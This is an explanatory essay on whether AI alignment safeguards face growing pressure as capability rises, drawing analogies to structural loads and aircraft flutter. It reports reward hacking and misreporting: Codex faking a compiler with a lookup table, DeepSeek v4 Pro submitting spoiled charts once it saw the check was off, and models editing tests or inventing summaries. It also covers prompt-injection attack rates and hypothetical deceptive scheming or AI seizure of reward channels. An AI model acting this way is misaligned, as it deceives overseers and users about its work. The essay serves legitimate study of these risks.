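# Does the load on AI alignment grow with the capability of the system being designed?

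## Loads, margins and what alignment has to withstand

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if it pursues what its designers intend, and misaligned if it does not. Developers try to train systems to be aligned, then test whether they succeeded, and every few months they start again with a more capable system. Capability means how well a system finds ways to reach goals across tasks, including ways its designers did not think of. Whether methods that were good enough for one system will be good enough for its successor depends on how much the methods have to withstand, which structural engineers describe with established terms such as load and margin.

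### Load, strength and safety factor

A load is whatever a design must withstand. For a beam, it is mostly weight. If a beam fails at 30 tonnes and its designer expects it to carry at most 20, its strength is 30 tonnes and its load is 20. The margin is strength minus load, or 10 tonnes, and the safety factor is strength divided by load, or 30/20 = 1.5. The designer leaves this margin because neither number is known exactly. Steel is sometimes a little weaker than its specification, and tenants sometimes move in heavier machines than they promised.

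Regulators often fix the safety factor in advance. In eCFR's *Title 14*, the online text of US aviation rules, a helicopter's limit loads are "the maximum loads to be expected in service". The structure must survive an ultimate load, normally 1.5 times the limit load, for instance in a static test lasting at least three seconds. The limit load is an estimate, so if it is too low, the real safety factor is below 1.5.

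The same is true of the beam. If it is moved to a building where it must carry 25 tonnes, its safety factor is 1.2. At 30 tonnes the factor is 1 and there is no margin left, and at 35 tonnes the beam fails. The steel is the same in each case, so "a beam with a safety factor of 1.5" is an incomplete description without the load.

Whether a structure holds depends on the kind of load as well as the amount. A beam supported at both ends that breaks under 30 tonnes spread evenly along it will break under about 15 tonnes at the middle, because a weight there causes twice the peak bending stress of the same weight spread out. In Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, an article on aircraft structures, each margin therefore applies to only one load condition, at one place on a part, for one way of failing.

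### How developers make an AI model, and what safeguards it

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of values set during training, and hardly at all on rules written by a programmer.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large amount of text, and its numerical values are adjusted so that it better predicts what comes next. It learns grammar, facts and programming languages, and it can imitate a swindler as readily as a doctor. In post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant. Some of this work uses ratings from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. Some uses scores that a computer can assign, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The training procedure then makes whatever scored well more likely, which researchers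 call reinforcement learning.

The *System Card* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 follows this outline. The training data came from the public web, other datasets and the output of other models. After pretraining, the company trained the network towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. Workers from outside platforms choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones.

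In AI alignment, safeguards do the job that beams do in a structure. A safeguard is anything meant to keep a system's behaviour acceptable. The training signal is one, since its ratings and scores determine which behaviour the training reinforces. Tests before release are another. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which one AI model put the new one into awkward simulated situations, while another graded the new model's conduct on several dozen dimensions. The filters and permission checks that developers put around a finished model are also safeguards. So are its learned values, the lasting tendencies that training has left in the network, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests or to admit a failure.

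Learned values matter most where nothing checks the model's work. *why do models task game*, a post from August 2026, describes an experiment that isolates these values fairly well. The researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a program draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds, and to submit the work only if it succeeded. The automated check that would have caught spoiled charts was out of service, and the model could read this in the project's notes. In 2 of 77 runs, the model got under the limit by spoiling the charts, noted in its written reasoning that the check would not catch this, and submitted the work as ready.

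A failure rate like that is about the closest thing alignment has to a measured strength. The terms load and margin are less precise for AI than for steel, because nobody can directly measure the load at which a training signal fails. The load on a safeguard is the pressure that tends to make it fail, and it can be observed mainly through its effects, since the same safeguard fails more often under more pressure.

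### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Much of that pressure is possible because what designers can measure differs from what they want. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. A school that wants pupils to learn measures their marks, and a developer that wants a helpful assistant measures ratings. A proxy works as long as most of the options that score well on it are also good.

How long that lasts depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high scores on some measure. Keeping the best of a million essays exerts far more pressure than keeping the better of two, and one of the million may score well for a reason unrelated to quality. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once the proxy is strongly optimized. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

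When the link breaks, the system scores well on the stated objective without doing what the designer intended. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who gets the right homework answers by copying them from another student. They also describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting one block onto the other is hard, so the arm learned to flip the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. The learning algorithm worked well, but the objective accidentally rewarded flipping the block as well as stacking it.

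Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger case in *SpecBench*. They asked AI coding agents, which write, run and revise code over many steps, to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which tried each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the same features without adding requirements, so a program that passed the visible tests honestly should pass the hidden ones too.

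One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex at one point wrote a real one. Later in the same run, it replaced the real compiler with a fake that looked up answers in a table, which Codex had made by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the outputs.

| Codex's compiler | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
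|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempt | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |

The search procedure that ran the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the fake. The visible score had been a decent proxy for the genuine attempt, overstating its performance by ten points. Choosing the fake raised the visible score from 53% to 97% but lost all the real performance the score was meant to measure.

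Fraud this plain was rare in the experiment. More often, an agent built something like a database that handled each feature in isolation but broke down when a query combined them. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues also count this as reward hacking, though they add that it was not deliberate. A mediocre programmer would leave the same gap between visible and hidden test scores, so the size of the gap alone cannot distinguish gaming from incompetence.

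Some tests do separate them. *Truthgate* (2026) draws its tasks from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose tests no legitimate solution can pass, so any model that passes has gamed them. Leading models often do pass, for example by editing the tests or redefining equality in the code.

None of this requires a motive. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines a gamed action as one that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation, whatever the model's reason for taking it. Several of the paper's cases resemble office work. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, had a batch of tasks that included summarizing an article, but the article's file was empty. The model read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. In another,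 a model acting as a salesperson on the last day of the quarter could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

### Random faults and searched-for faults

Much of ordinary safety work assumes that if a failure needs a rare combination of circumstances, it will rarely happen, and the designer can work out how rarely. This reasoning works for snow on a roof, because where the snow lands doesn't depend on which rafter is weakest. It breaks down when something chooses the circumstances because they cause failure.

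Suppose a chatbot's filter works on every message except those that contain one particular twelve-digit number. There are a trillion such numbers. If a million messages arrive each day, each containing a random twelve-digit number, the filter will fail about once every 2,700 years. A tester who tries a million random messages will almost certainly find nothing and may approve the filter in good faith.

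Now suppose an attacker is trying to get through the filter, and the filter leaks a little information by replying a fraction of a second later for each correct leading digit. The attacker tries the ten possible first digits, keeps the one that delayed the reply, and moves on to the next digit. This takes at most 120 messages, or an hour at two messages a minute.

The fault is still just as rare, and only the way of choosing inputs has changed. Without the leak, the attacker could do little better than the random messages, so not every search can reach every hidden fault. The results of a search depend on how many tries it gets, how much information each one gives, and how well that information is used. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs or plans chosen because they cause failure, rather than at random. It requires a different way of thinking from the usual one in engineering.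 *The Security Mindset*, a 2008 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, says that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

Measurements on AI models show that how often attacks succeed depends heavily on the attacker. The security firm Gray Swan has an automated attacker, Shade, which tries to trick coding agents with instructions planted in the material they read. Anthropic reports that Shade made 200 attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 in each of 40 scenarios, succeeding in 0.3% of attempts and at least once in 7 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on a more varied set of attacks. Against the same model, it succeeded in 19% of attempts and at least once in 36 scenarios.

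Sonnet 5's 99.7% resistance rate was accurate for the attacker it was tested against, just as a beam's safety factor of 1.5 is accurate for the loads in its first building. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, harsher than what it expects in the real world, so the 19% doesn't predict how often the model will fail in ordinary use. It does show that a success rate against one attacker is a poor guide to the rate against another.

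In the compiler case, though, the agent and the procedure around it were looking for a high score, not attacking anything, and they found the hole in the visible tests much as an attacker would have. Similarly, some of the practice tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 opened on a login screen, gave the model no password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic had checked its tasks for such loopholes before using them, but with older, less capable models that could not find some of the loopholes the new one found. It also had not rechecked older tasks after improving its checks. When it later audited every task of this kind, about half either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to do it.

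In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Yet among the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested, the more capable models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, because they more often built genuine solutions. The evidence therefore does not immediately settle whether the load on an AI's safeguards stays constant as the system improves or, if it rises, why.

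## The argument that the load grows with capability

The argument for a growing load starts from the difference between faults that occur at random and faults that something searches for. In this argument, the AI itself does the searching, and the pressure on its safeguards rises as it gets better at finding ways to reach its goals. A margin that was ample for one system then shrinks for its successor, even if the safeguard is unchanged. Writers on AI safety assembled this argument over about eight years, borrowing heavily from computer security.

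### How the argument developed

The central idea appears in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI. In the dialogue, a security professional named Coral describes a flaw like the one in the twelve-digit filter, but so rare that random inputs would not hit it before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the system might still find it.

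The other character, Amber, concludes that programmers have a hard time because their opponent may be cleverer than they are. Coral calls this almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Coral argues that any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a machine into states its programmers never imagined. Without this correction, the lesson would hardly apply to AI, since AI designers don't set out to build an opponent.

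Yudkowsky and his co-editors had described the same difficulty in terms of logic in *AI safety mindset*, an online article last updated in August 2017. A bridge builder has to find one design that stays up, whereas a cryptographer has to find one on which every attack fails, or at least every attack the opponents can think of. If the opponents become able to think of more attacks, an unchanged design that survived last year may fail this year.

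The dependence on capability became explicit a year later, when Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asked what happens to a plan for aligning an AI if the AI turns out stronger or weaker than expected. He distinguished three kinds of robustness:

- **Robustness to scaling up** means that the design does not rely on the AI being too weak to do something. As a test, Garrabrant suggests imagining that the AI actually reached the maximum of whatever it optimizes. Designers may, for instance, add restrictions so that the best way of doing a task has a side effect they like. A stronger AI finds a way around the restrictions.
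- **Robustness to scaling down** means that the design does not rely on the AI being strong enough. Suppose an AI takes only those actions that it predicts people would approve of. If it predicts people badly, its errors can multiply until it pursues what looks like a random goal. Garrabrant doubts that a design can keep working at low capability, but it can fail gracefully.
- **Robustness to relative scale** means that the design does not rely on its parts being about equally strong. If one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them, and only the suggester improves, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

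Only scaling up directly supports the argument that the load grows. Scaling down counts against a simple version of it, because the AI that predicts human approval becomes safer as it becomes more capable. Relative scale suggests that what matters is the gap between whatever searches for options and whatever checks them, which can stay the same while both improve. Garrabrant wrote that he wanted to communicate a concept, not to persuade. He allowed that developers may have to depend on systems that are not very robust to scale and be careful not to push them too far.

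A year later, Ben Pace (2019) argued in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that the pressure comes from the system itself. He was responding to Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, who had argued that people who understand how things work and build them deliberately are more likely to get things that do what they want. Pace also mentioned the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that building bridges that stay up is simply part of building bridges. He answered that an AI that is not quite right is like a bridge that may look for its own weak points, hide them from the engineers, and wait until it can bring the whole structure down at once.

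Pace argued that making a useful AI more powerful strengthens all the optimization running through it, including any that works against its designers. He doubted that partial oversight would help much. By analogy, if prison guards start watching office block 17, prisoners who planned to dig a tunnel there will dig it in block 18.

In a later forum debate about GPT-3, a language model from 2020, one participant compared alignment research to bridge design. An engineer who wants to extend a bridge design first works out which part will fail when everything gets longer. The participant argued that researchers who want to use an alignment method on stronger systems should likewise find out exactly how it fails under load as capability grows.

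Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with current methods would cause human extinction. *IABIED Book Review* recounts that Chapter 10 compares alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. By this point the argument is mostly about testing. Below some level of capability, an AI cannot kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. Above that level it could, so it must never try. Developers can run their tests only before an AI reaches that level, but they need the results to hold once it has passed it.

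The book's online supplement illustrates this with a co-worker called Bob. Readers quote the passage under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a post about the book. Someone considering making Bob dictator of a country might first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. They would learn little from the trial, because the townspeople can still beat Bob up and take the job away, and Bob knows it. He also could not order the army to intimidate parliament, as he could if he ran the country.

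### The premises

Put together, these texts support an argument with five premises.

1. Every practical safeguard has flaws, so some options would defeat it.
2. The system searches over options.
3. The search widens as capability grows.
4. The options that exploit flaws are among those the search favours.
5. The designers set the margin when the system was less capable.

The conclusion is that, for any fixed margin, there is some level of capability that exceeds it.

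Let *F* be the set of options that defeat a safeguard, and let *A*(*c*) be the set of options that a system of capability *c* can find. Premise 1 is that *F* is not empty. Premise 5 is that the designers know only that *A*(*c*₀) contains nothing from *F*, where *c*₀ is the capability of the system they tested. The margin is how much further the search must reach to find the easiest member of *F*. If *A*(*c*) keeps growing, it eventually includes that option, and by premise 4 the system then tends to choose it.

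Premise 3 doesn't justify the word "eventually". A search can widen with every new system and still never reach *F*, just as a load that creeps from 20 tonnes towards 29 never breaks a beam that holds 30. The conclusion follows only if the search has no ceiling below the easiest flaw. Pace's own example of growing pressure shows that ceilings are possible. He says Google had to become expert in security because people kept trying to game its search rankings, but that this pressure has since levelled off and probably won't rise again unless somebody builds superintelligent AI. Garrabrant expected large jumps because he thought AI was early on a logistic curve, which flattens at the top. The argument depends heavily on how high that top is, and the premises don't establish this.

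Each premise could also be false.

**Premise 1** is false for any safeguard that has no flaws. As Coral says, if a system has no way of misbehaving, an attacker's intelligence makes no difference. Her example of a step in that direction is password storage. A cautious programmer hides the file of passwords, or encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds much less security than it seems to, because an attacker who can read two of them can probably read the rest. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled form from which nobody can practically recover the password, so a thief who reads the file still cannot log in.

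But flawless safeguards are hard to recognize. *AI safety mindset* includes a story about a builder who proves mathematically that a program only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope" to a password, then locks the machine in a fortress. A cryptographer points out that the program has the same timing leak as the twelve-digit filter. The proof was correct, but it covered only the program's answers, not their timing.

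**Premise 2** is false for a system that doesn't search, or that searches only among options people have already approved. Yudkowsky's dialogue recommends something like the second kind of system, in which an AI that discovers a new capability waits for an operator to approve its use, so that the designers don't have to guess how fast it will improve. A reply under Pace's post suggests that powerful AI systems may be very capable without pursuing explicit goals, as people often seem to be. Even then, training has searched over many possible versions of the system, so the premise could be true of training even if it is false of the finished AI.

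**Premise 3** can mean either that a more capable system searches harder among the same options or that it gains new options. Yudkowsky relies on both readings in a later list of difficulties that MIRI published. He says that a powerful AI examines possibilities that people do not, and that a higher level of intelligence gives it new ways to act in the world and new ways to think. The premise fails where capability doesn't help with the flaw. Without the timing leak, a brilliant attacker would be no better at guessing a random twelve-digit number than a dull one.

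**Premise 4** is probably the most disputable. One reason to accept it is that designers often misjudge which option scores best on an objective. *AI safety mindset* gives the example of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI would do science and create art if its goal were to get better at compressing what it senses. Science does help with compression, since a law of nature summarizes many observations. But an AI would do far better by setting up a device that sends it an encrypted stream of zeros and then reveals the key. The stream looks random and cannot be compressed until the AI has the key, which lets it compress the whole stream to almost nothing.

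One reason to doubt the argument is that an exploit has no advantage if an honest option scores as well and takes no more effort. That may be why Zhao and colleagues saw a smaller gap between visible and hidden tests in more capable models, which could more often write the real program. Another reason, from the replies to Pace, is that extreme and peculiar outcomes are good for only a few goals, so an AI that is unsure exactly what people want has reason to avoid them.

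In **Premise 5**, Anthropic checked the practice tasks for Mythos 5.1 with older models, which missed loopholes that the new one found. But a company can repeat its checks with each new model, and then the margin is no longer fixed. The safeguard may get stronger too. One objection in *IABIED Book Review* is that, unlike rockets, AI models often become more robust as they get bigger, and better at understanding what people intend. If learned values improve as fast as the search widens, the margin doesn't shrink even though the load grows.

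The discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* is mainly about whether repeated checks are enough. An alignment researcher expects a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, whose bad tendencies grow, shrink or stay the same gradually. Developers would then see failures in the real world well before one could kill everybody. Other participants reply that this sequence lacks the crucial test, because an AI that could take over is in a situation no earlier model faced, and a sensible schemer would not reveal its intentions beforehand. One adds that models often look fine under a little optimization pressure and go wrong under more.

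In his list, Yudkowsky guesses that about half of superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear only after an AI starts deliberately behaving well to deceive its developers. No data support this guess. He also expects fast gains in capability to break many safeguards at about the same time, leaving little chance to repair one before the next fails. Whether this happens depends on how quickly capability rises between checks, which developers can partly control.

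### Three readings of the load

Premise 4 leaves open why a search would favour options that defeat a safeguard. There are two answers, and a third version of the argument hardly needs the premise. The three readings are easy to confuse because they all predict more trouble from more capable systems. But they fare differently against the conditional reply, which is that a system pushes against its safeguards only if it is already misaligned.

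On the **hostile reading**, the system has goals that conflict with its designers' and tries to defeat the safeguard. Pace's bridge and the dictator Bob are both examples. The load depends on both the system's skill and its intent, so without the intent there is no load, however skilled the system is. The conditional reply is therefore a direct objection to this reading.

Yudkowsky largely accepts the reply as a statement about good design. *AI safety mindset* concedes that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this "a large 'if'". Its Omni Test is whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the designers have built the wrong AI and should not count on its weakness. The dialogue similarly advises never running a search that would hurt you if it succeeded. Neither text recommends relying on a bigger margin against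 a hostile AI. The disagreement is about how hard it is to build an AI that passes such a test, and how anyone would know that it had passed.

On the **selective reading**, the search finds flaws even though nothing is trying to defeat the safeguard. The coding agent that replaced its compiler with a lookup table, for example, was trying to raise a test score. The conditional reply only partly works here. An AI that pursues what its designers intend will reject an exploit it recognizes, but it cannot reject a flawed plan that it mistakes for a good one. Some of the selection also happens outside the AI, for example when training reinforces whatever the graders happened to like.

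The selective and hostile readings are related. According to one reply to Pace, the root problem is optimization that finds loopholes, and adversarial optimization is likely to follow if designers handle the loopholes badly. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, shows how this could happen. It tries only to maximize the number arriving on its reward channel, which Hutter imagined its creators would control. As his student Nick Hay and others pointed out, AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the channel and preventing anyone from taking it back, even though it has no hostility toward its creators.

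On the **stakes reading**, a more capable system need not put more load on the safeguard, but each failure does more harm. An assistant that gets one order in ten thousand wrong is good enough for buying stationery but may not be for dosing patients. Strictly speaking, this raises the required safety factor, not the load. *AI safety mindset* gives an example with no adversary. If NASA's engineers learned that a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix the bug, however unlikely that was, because they can't repair the probe after launch.

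The conditional reply does not weaken this reading, since an aligned system can still make mistakes, and they matter more as people trust it with more. Another reply to Pace rejects his picture of a bridge at war with itself but reaches a similar conclusion. Its author argues that even if nothing is working against a tool that detects hostile AI, one random miss could let a hostile system through, and the mistake would then be hard to correct. Developers would therefore need very low failure rates.

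## How this compares with loads in ordinary engineering

Civil engineering has no equivalent of Pace's bridge, which looks for its own weak points, but engineers do deal with loads that come from the structure itself and grow as the structure gets better at its job. Aircraft designers have dealt with such loads for more than a century, and bridge builders encountered them in the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

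### Loads that a design produces

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fell in November 1940, a few months after it opened, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. According to STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, federal investigators concluded that its designers had made it strong enough for every static, or steady, force that engineers usually considered, including wind. But the deck was unusually light, shallow and narrow for its length, and that morning it began to twist. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the state's transportation department, explains that the twisting came to control the swirls of air around the deck, and the air then reinforced the twisting. Engineers call such motion self-excited, but they still disagree about the details of this collapse.

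The investigators added that rules for stiffness against static forces do not necessarily apply to moving ones. The bridge had an adequate margin against static forces but not against moving ones. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had taken an accepted theory of suspension bridges further than anyone before him, towards a longer and slimmer span, and the slimness made the bridge vulnerable to a load that had little effect on heavier bridges.

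At Tacoma the wind at least came from outside. An aircraft makes its own wind by flying, so the load depends directly on its performance. The danger is flutter, a self-excited oscillation of a wing or tail that can tear it off. Embry-Riddle's *Unsteady Aerodynamics, Aeroelasticity, & Flutter*, a chapter in an aerospace textbook, introduces it with a wing that can only twist. When the wing twists by a small angle θ, its stiffness *K* pulls it back with a moment (a turning force) of *K*θ. The twist also changes how the air strikes the wing, which adds a moment of

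½ρ*V*²*c*²*C*θ

in the direction of the twist. Here ρ is the density of the air, *V* the airspeed, *c* the width of the wing from front to back, and *C* a number for how strongly the air reinforces a twist. The angle θ appears in both moments, so the wing's own movement sets the size of the load. The load also grows with the square of the airspeed, while the stiffness stays the same. The two are equal at the critical speed

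*V*f = √(2*K* / ρ*c*²*C*).

Below that speed, the air cancels part of the stiffness. Suppose a steady push would twist the wing by 1 degree in still air. The same push has a larger effect as the aircraft speeds up:

| Airspeed, as a share of the critical speed | Stiffness cancelled by the air | Twist from the same push |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1.3° |
| 75% | 56% | 2.3° |
| 90% | 81% | 5.3° |
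| 95% | 90% | 10.3° |
| 100% | 100% | no limit |

A wing that can only twist will twist off without oscillating, which engineers call divergence. Flutter usually combines two motions, such as bending and twisting. Their frequencies move closer together as the airspeed rises, until each swing gains more energy from the air than it loses and the oscillation grows. The air forces still rise with the square of the speed, so in the simple case doubling the critical speed requires four times the stiffness, which adds weight.

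The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, deals with this by attaching a speed to every approval. FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) describes a rule that manufacturers must show an airliner is free of flutter up to 15% above its design dive speed. The air forces depend on the square of the speed, so the load margin is about 32% (1.15² ≈ 1.32). In the 1940s the speed margin was 20%, which gave a load margin of 44%.

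If an airliner has a design dive speed of 400 knots, its manufacturer must show stability up to 460. If a successor with an identical wing had a design dive speed of 480 knots, a dive to that speed would exceed the first aircraft's entire margin. The manufacturer would have to show stability up to 552 knots, and would normally have to flight-test the aircraft for flutter again. The FAA makes an exception only for minor changes that analysis or ground tests show to have a negligible effect. Sometimes the remedy is to fly slower. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, lists speed limits on aircraft with added fuel tanks among the remedies for recent problems.

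The history of flutter looks much like what the growing-load argument predicts, with each gain in speed strengthening old loads and sometimes introducing a new one. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe 1995), a NASA report, describes wing flutter becoming more common as speeds rose after the First World War, and air racers running into it repeatedly as they tried to break records. Control surfaces began to buzz near the speed of sound, and above it pilots met panel flutter, in which waves run through the aircraft's skin.

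Kehoe also gives three reasons why flutter tests remain dangerous, and each has a parallel in AI testing. Test pilots have to fly close to the critical speed before any instability shows. Engineers cannot reliably extrapolate from how quickly vibrations die away at lower speeds. And a stable aircraft can become unstable within a few knots. A test can also miss flutter if it shakes the structure too gently. In the 1950s, engineers testing a vertical stabilizer jerked the rudder in flight and saw no flutter. When they used small rockets to shake the same structure harder, it fluttered 5 knots below the speed it had just passed.

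So ordinary engineering, like AI, has loads that come from the system itself and rise with its performance, margins that run out with the next model, and dangers that milder tests miss.

### Magnitude and selection

An important difference between flutter and the load in the growing-load argument is that flutter is not aimed at weak points. Suppose a wing has 10,000 rivets, each carrying 500 newtons in normal flight. A sound rivet can hold 1,000 newtons, but one rivet is faulty and can hold only 600. The faulty rivet survives because it carries the same 500 newtons as the others.

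Now suppose a vandal has a tool that adds 200 newtons to any one rivet. A sound rivet holds, because 700 is well below 1,000, but the faulty one breaks. A vandal who picks a rivet at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking anything, while one with an X-ray machine finds the faulty rivet and breaks it on the first attempt. Both use the same force, but the second has better information about where to apply it.

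An ordinary load grows in magnitude, and a safety factor is a good defence against that. Selection makes a load more dangerous without making it larger. A vandal with an X-ray machine can find the one flawed rivet among 10,000, so strengthening the 9,999 sound ones does not help.

A wing also fails at its weakest point, since it flutters in whichever way has the lowest critical speed. But only a fairly small number of the ways it can vibrate matter, and engineers can calculate or measure them. A repair also tends to last, because the air does not adapt to exploit another weak part. Soon after Lockheed's Electra airliner entered service in the late 1950s, two of them broke up in the air because the wobble of the propellers passed through the engine mounts into the wings. Lockheed strengthened the mounts and thickened the skin of the wings, and the Electra became a reliable aircraft. As the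 Embry-Riddle chapter notes, the US Navy flew its relative, the P-3 Orion, until quite recently.

When a company repairs a hole in its computer security, attackers do look for another one. The repair makes one method useless, and they move their effort to the rest of the system. Gray Swan's stronger attacker broke through far more often than the first one did against the same model.

Selection also makes backups less reliable than the usual calculation suggests. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA generally lets manufacturers disregard combinations that occur less than once in a billion flight hours, so they could disregard this one. In MIRI's dialogue, an amateur reasons the same way about security, inventing twenty codes and applying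 them one after another in the belief that they cannot all be breakable. If each had an independent even chance of holding, all twenty would fail about one time in a million. Coral expects an intern at the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency, to break them all in an afternoon. The codes probably share mistakes because the same person invented them, and the intern is looking for an approach that gets through all of them.

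Aviation regulators do not fully trust multiplied failure probabilities either. Where an aircraft relies on its control system to prevent flutter, the FAA requires manufacturers to assume that two hydraulic systems fail together, whatever the calculated probability. Security engineers reason in a similar way, although they plan for an attacker and the FAA rule does not.

The coding agent that replaced its compiler with a lookup table is a case of selection. The procedure around it kept one program, out of all those it could have submitted, that happened to fit a gap in the tests. The agent put no more pressure on the tests than an honest programmer would have. The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the comparison with security because attackers make security hard, and a developer training an AI need not have one. The compiler case involved selection without an attacker.

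Another difference is that airspeed is a single number, which the pilot can read off a dial. Engineers can estimate the critical speed from equations and wind tunnel tests, so they know roughly how much margin they have. Nobody has either number for an AI's safeguards. Capability consists of many abilities that improve at different rates, and developers usually can't tell how far away the easiest flaw is without finding it. A developer may therefore know that the margin is shrinking without knowing whether a tenth or nine tenths of it has gone.

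### Strength and correctness

All this assumes that a safeguard has a margin. A 2021 online discussion of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's methods centered on whether safeguards have one.

Christiano was concerned with "egregiously misaligned" AI, which strategically deceives its designers and resists their corrections. He had described this as an extreme and rather strange way to fail, and thought it should be possible to avoid however the empirical facts turned out. A critic found that description bizarre, arguing that such behaviour is the default result of strongly optimizing for almost anything. The critic compared it to a buffer overflow, a common programming error that lets an attacker write to memory that should be off limits, except that nobody yet knows how to write code that prevents the AI's behaviour.

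Christiano changed his wording but kept the point. He compared the failure to opening a compressed file and finding that the computer has started sending every keystroke to a stranger. Careless programmers may well write software that allows this, but it is so far from what anyone wants from a program that opens files that good code should rule it out entirely, whatever turns out to be true about compression. He added that such a failure is not necessarily easy to avoid.

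Someone else said that most possible bridge designs fall down, yet a person who bet on newly finished bridges staying up would nearly always win. The critic answered that the bet depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody can do this for AI. Another participant pointed out that bridges fell quite often for thousands of years, before engineers had exact models.

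Christiano used the bridge differently. If someone asked him whether it should be possible to design a bridge that stands even in the worst case, he would wonder why anyone expected that. But if he had written some code that was now searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would conclude that he had made an avoidable mistake. One participant doubted that this meant much, replying that sitting on a live grenade is avoidable too. The same participant then suggested that the real distinction might be that every bridge has a load heavy enough to break it, however well it is engineered, whereas there is at least some way of building an AI that goes well.

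A large enough load can always exceed a safeguard's strength, but correctness does not depend on the size of the load. A lock that takes one burglar an hour to pick has strength, but a better burglar can open it in ten minutes. A wall with no door has no lock to pick, although someone may still knock the wall down. In the notation used earlier, a correct safeguard has an empty *F*, so it makes no difference how far the system's search extends.

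Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano here. In his dialogue, Coral says that defending a system with no way of misbehaving is "not an arm-wrestling contest" with the attacker. They disagree about whether anyone is likely to build such a system in time. Christiano said he was more optimistic mostly because he thought improvised methods would probably work until early AI systems had changed the situation.

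Ordinary engineering has both kinds of solution, and the equation for the twisting wing shows both. Increasing the stiffness *K* raises the critical speed, but a fast enough aircraft will still reach it. If the designer instead moves the axis about which the wing twists far enough forward, the air pushes against a twist rather than reinforcing it. *C* becomes negative, the formula for the critical speed no longer has a solution, and a faster flow holds the wing straighter. Early engineers often cured flutter in a similar way. After the first recorded case, on a British bomber in 1916, they joined the two halves of the elevator, which had been moving independently. They later prevented many cases of aileron flutter by adding weights to balance the ailerons about their hinges.

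Such a solution is only as good as the description of the problem. The wing with a negative *C* is safe from one kind of twisting, but its equation leaves out bending and the panel flutter that appeared with supersonic flight. The proof for the program that could only answer "Yep" or "Nope" left out timing. Christiano expected that, for almost any practical cryptographic system that supposedly has a proof of security, an outsider with some theoretical training could describe attacks the proof does not cover. A correct proof stays correct as attackers get stronger, but a stronger attacker is more likely to find what the description left out.

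Alignment resembles strength where good behaviour depends on the AI failing to find something, such as a way past a filter, a monitor or an imperfect test, because a more capable system can find it. It resembles correctness where the AI's own aims give safeguards nothing to stop, because greater skill then serves the same aims. But training produces tendencies, and developers can observe these only in a sample of situations. The tendency that usually kept DeepSeek v4 Pro from submitting spoiled charts is still a kind of strength, because it fails in some circumstances and nobody has a complete list of them.

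Whether designers can hope to rule out a failure entirely also depends on the type of failure. Christiano thought they could reasonably hope to rule out an AI secretly planning to kill its operator, because that is so unlike ordinary work. He did not think this was true of lawbreaking in general. Some lawbreaking would take gross negligence to allow, but much of it differs only by degree from legal conduct, and there a designer can probably do no better than a low rate of error.

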